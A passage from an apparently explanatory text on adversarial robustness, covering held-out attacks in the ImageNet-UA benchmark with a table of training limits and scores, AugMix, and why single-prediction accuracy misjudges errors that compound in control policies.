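The gain against warping is some of the best evidence that smoothness protects beyond the errors used to enforce it, because warping moves parts of the image instead of adding a small error to each pixel. Testing with the familiar attack alone would have shown almost none of this benefit. But the penalty lowered clean accuracy by up to ten points, and an attacker free to choose the method still fooled the networks on nearly nine in ten images.

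### Attacks held out of training

A defence can also fit its training attack too closely. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that developers should keep out of training. They include elastic warping, errors in an image's compressed version, and fog and snow whose patterns an optimiser chooses to do the most harm. Random fog and snow from the same programs barely affected the classifiers, while the optimised versions caused confident mistakes.

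The score for each attack is a network's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy among networks trained on that attack. The table shows how these scores changed as Kang and colleagues raised the limit on ℓ∞ errors in training, measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Mean score, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
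| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on small errors tripled the held-out score, so robustness carried over to other attacks. As the limit rose past 4, the network became more robust to the attack used in training but less robust to the others. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop in the held-out score, which fell by a quarter between limits of 4 and 32 while clean accuracy fell by about a sixth.

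Training on ℓ2 errors did better, scoring 50.7 on held-out attacks. It substantially improved the score for every held-out attack except fog, which Yin and colleagues had also found to be a weakness. Training on both kinds of error raised the score only to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random image transformations and uses no attacks, raised the held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 on another set of networks, with no loss of clean accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, which presents a later version of the benchmark, introduces eighteen new attacks and identifies a range of other defences that help.

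### What a single prediction leaves out

A policy's mistakes affect later steps, unlike a classifier's, so the same error rate can lead to very different returns. If a policy has an independent 1% chance of error at each step and any error ends the task, it completes 13% of 200-step episodes. If it can correct each error at the next step, it may lose almost no return.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how errors at different time steps are related. Camera noise changes from frame to frame, while fog stays for the whole episode and may push the policy's actions in the same direction at every step. As in the earlier linear example, a policy that handles random errors well may still do badly under a constant one. Training on noise may therefore be a worse tradeoff for a policy than for a classifier, because it protects against errors that partly cancel over time and can increase sensitivity to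 errors that build up.

Image tests also cover only observation errors. The theorem of Dai and colleagues assumes that the right answer for an image stays the same when an attacker alters the image. That assumption fails when the physics changes. Stronger gravity on the pendulum, for example, changes the right action for a given reading.
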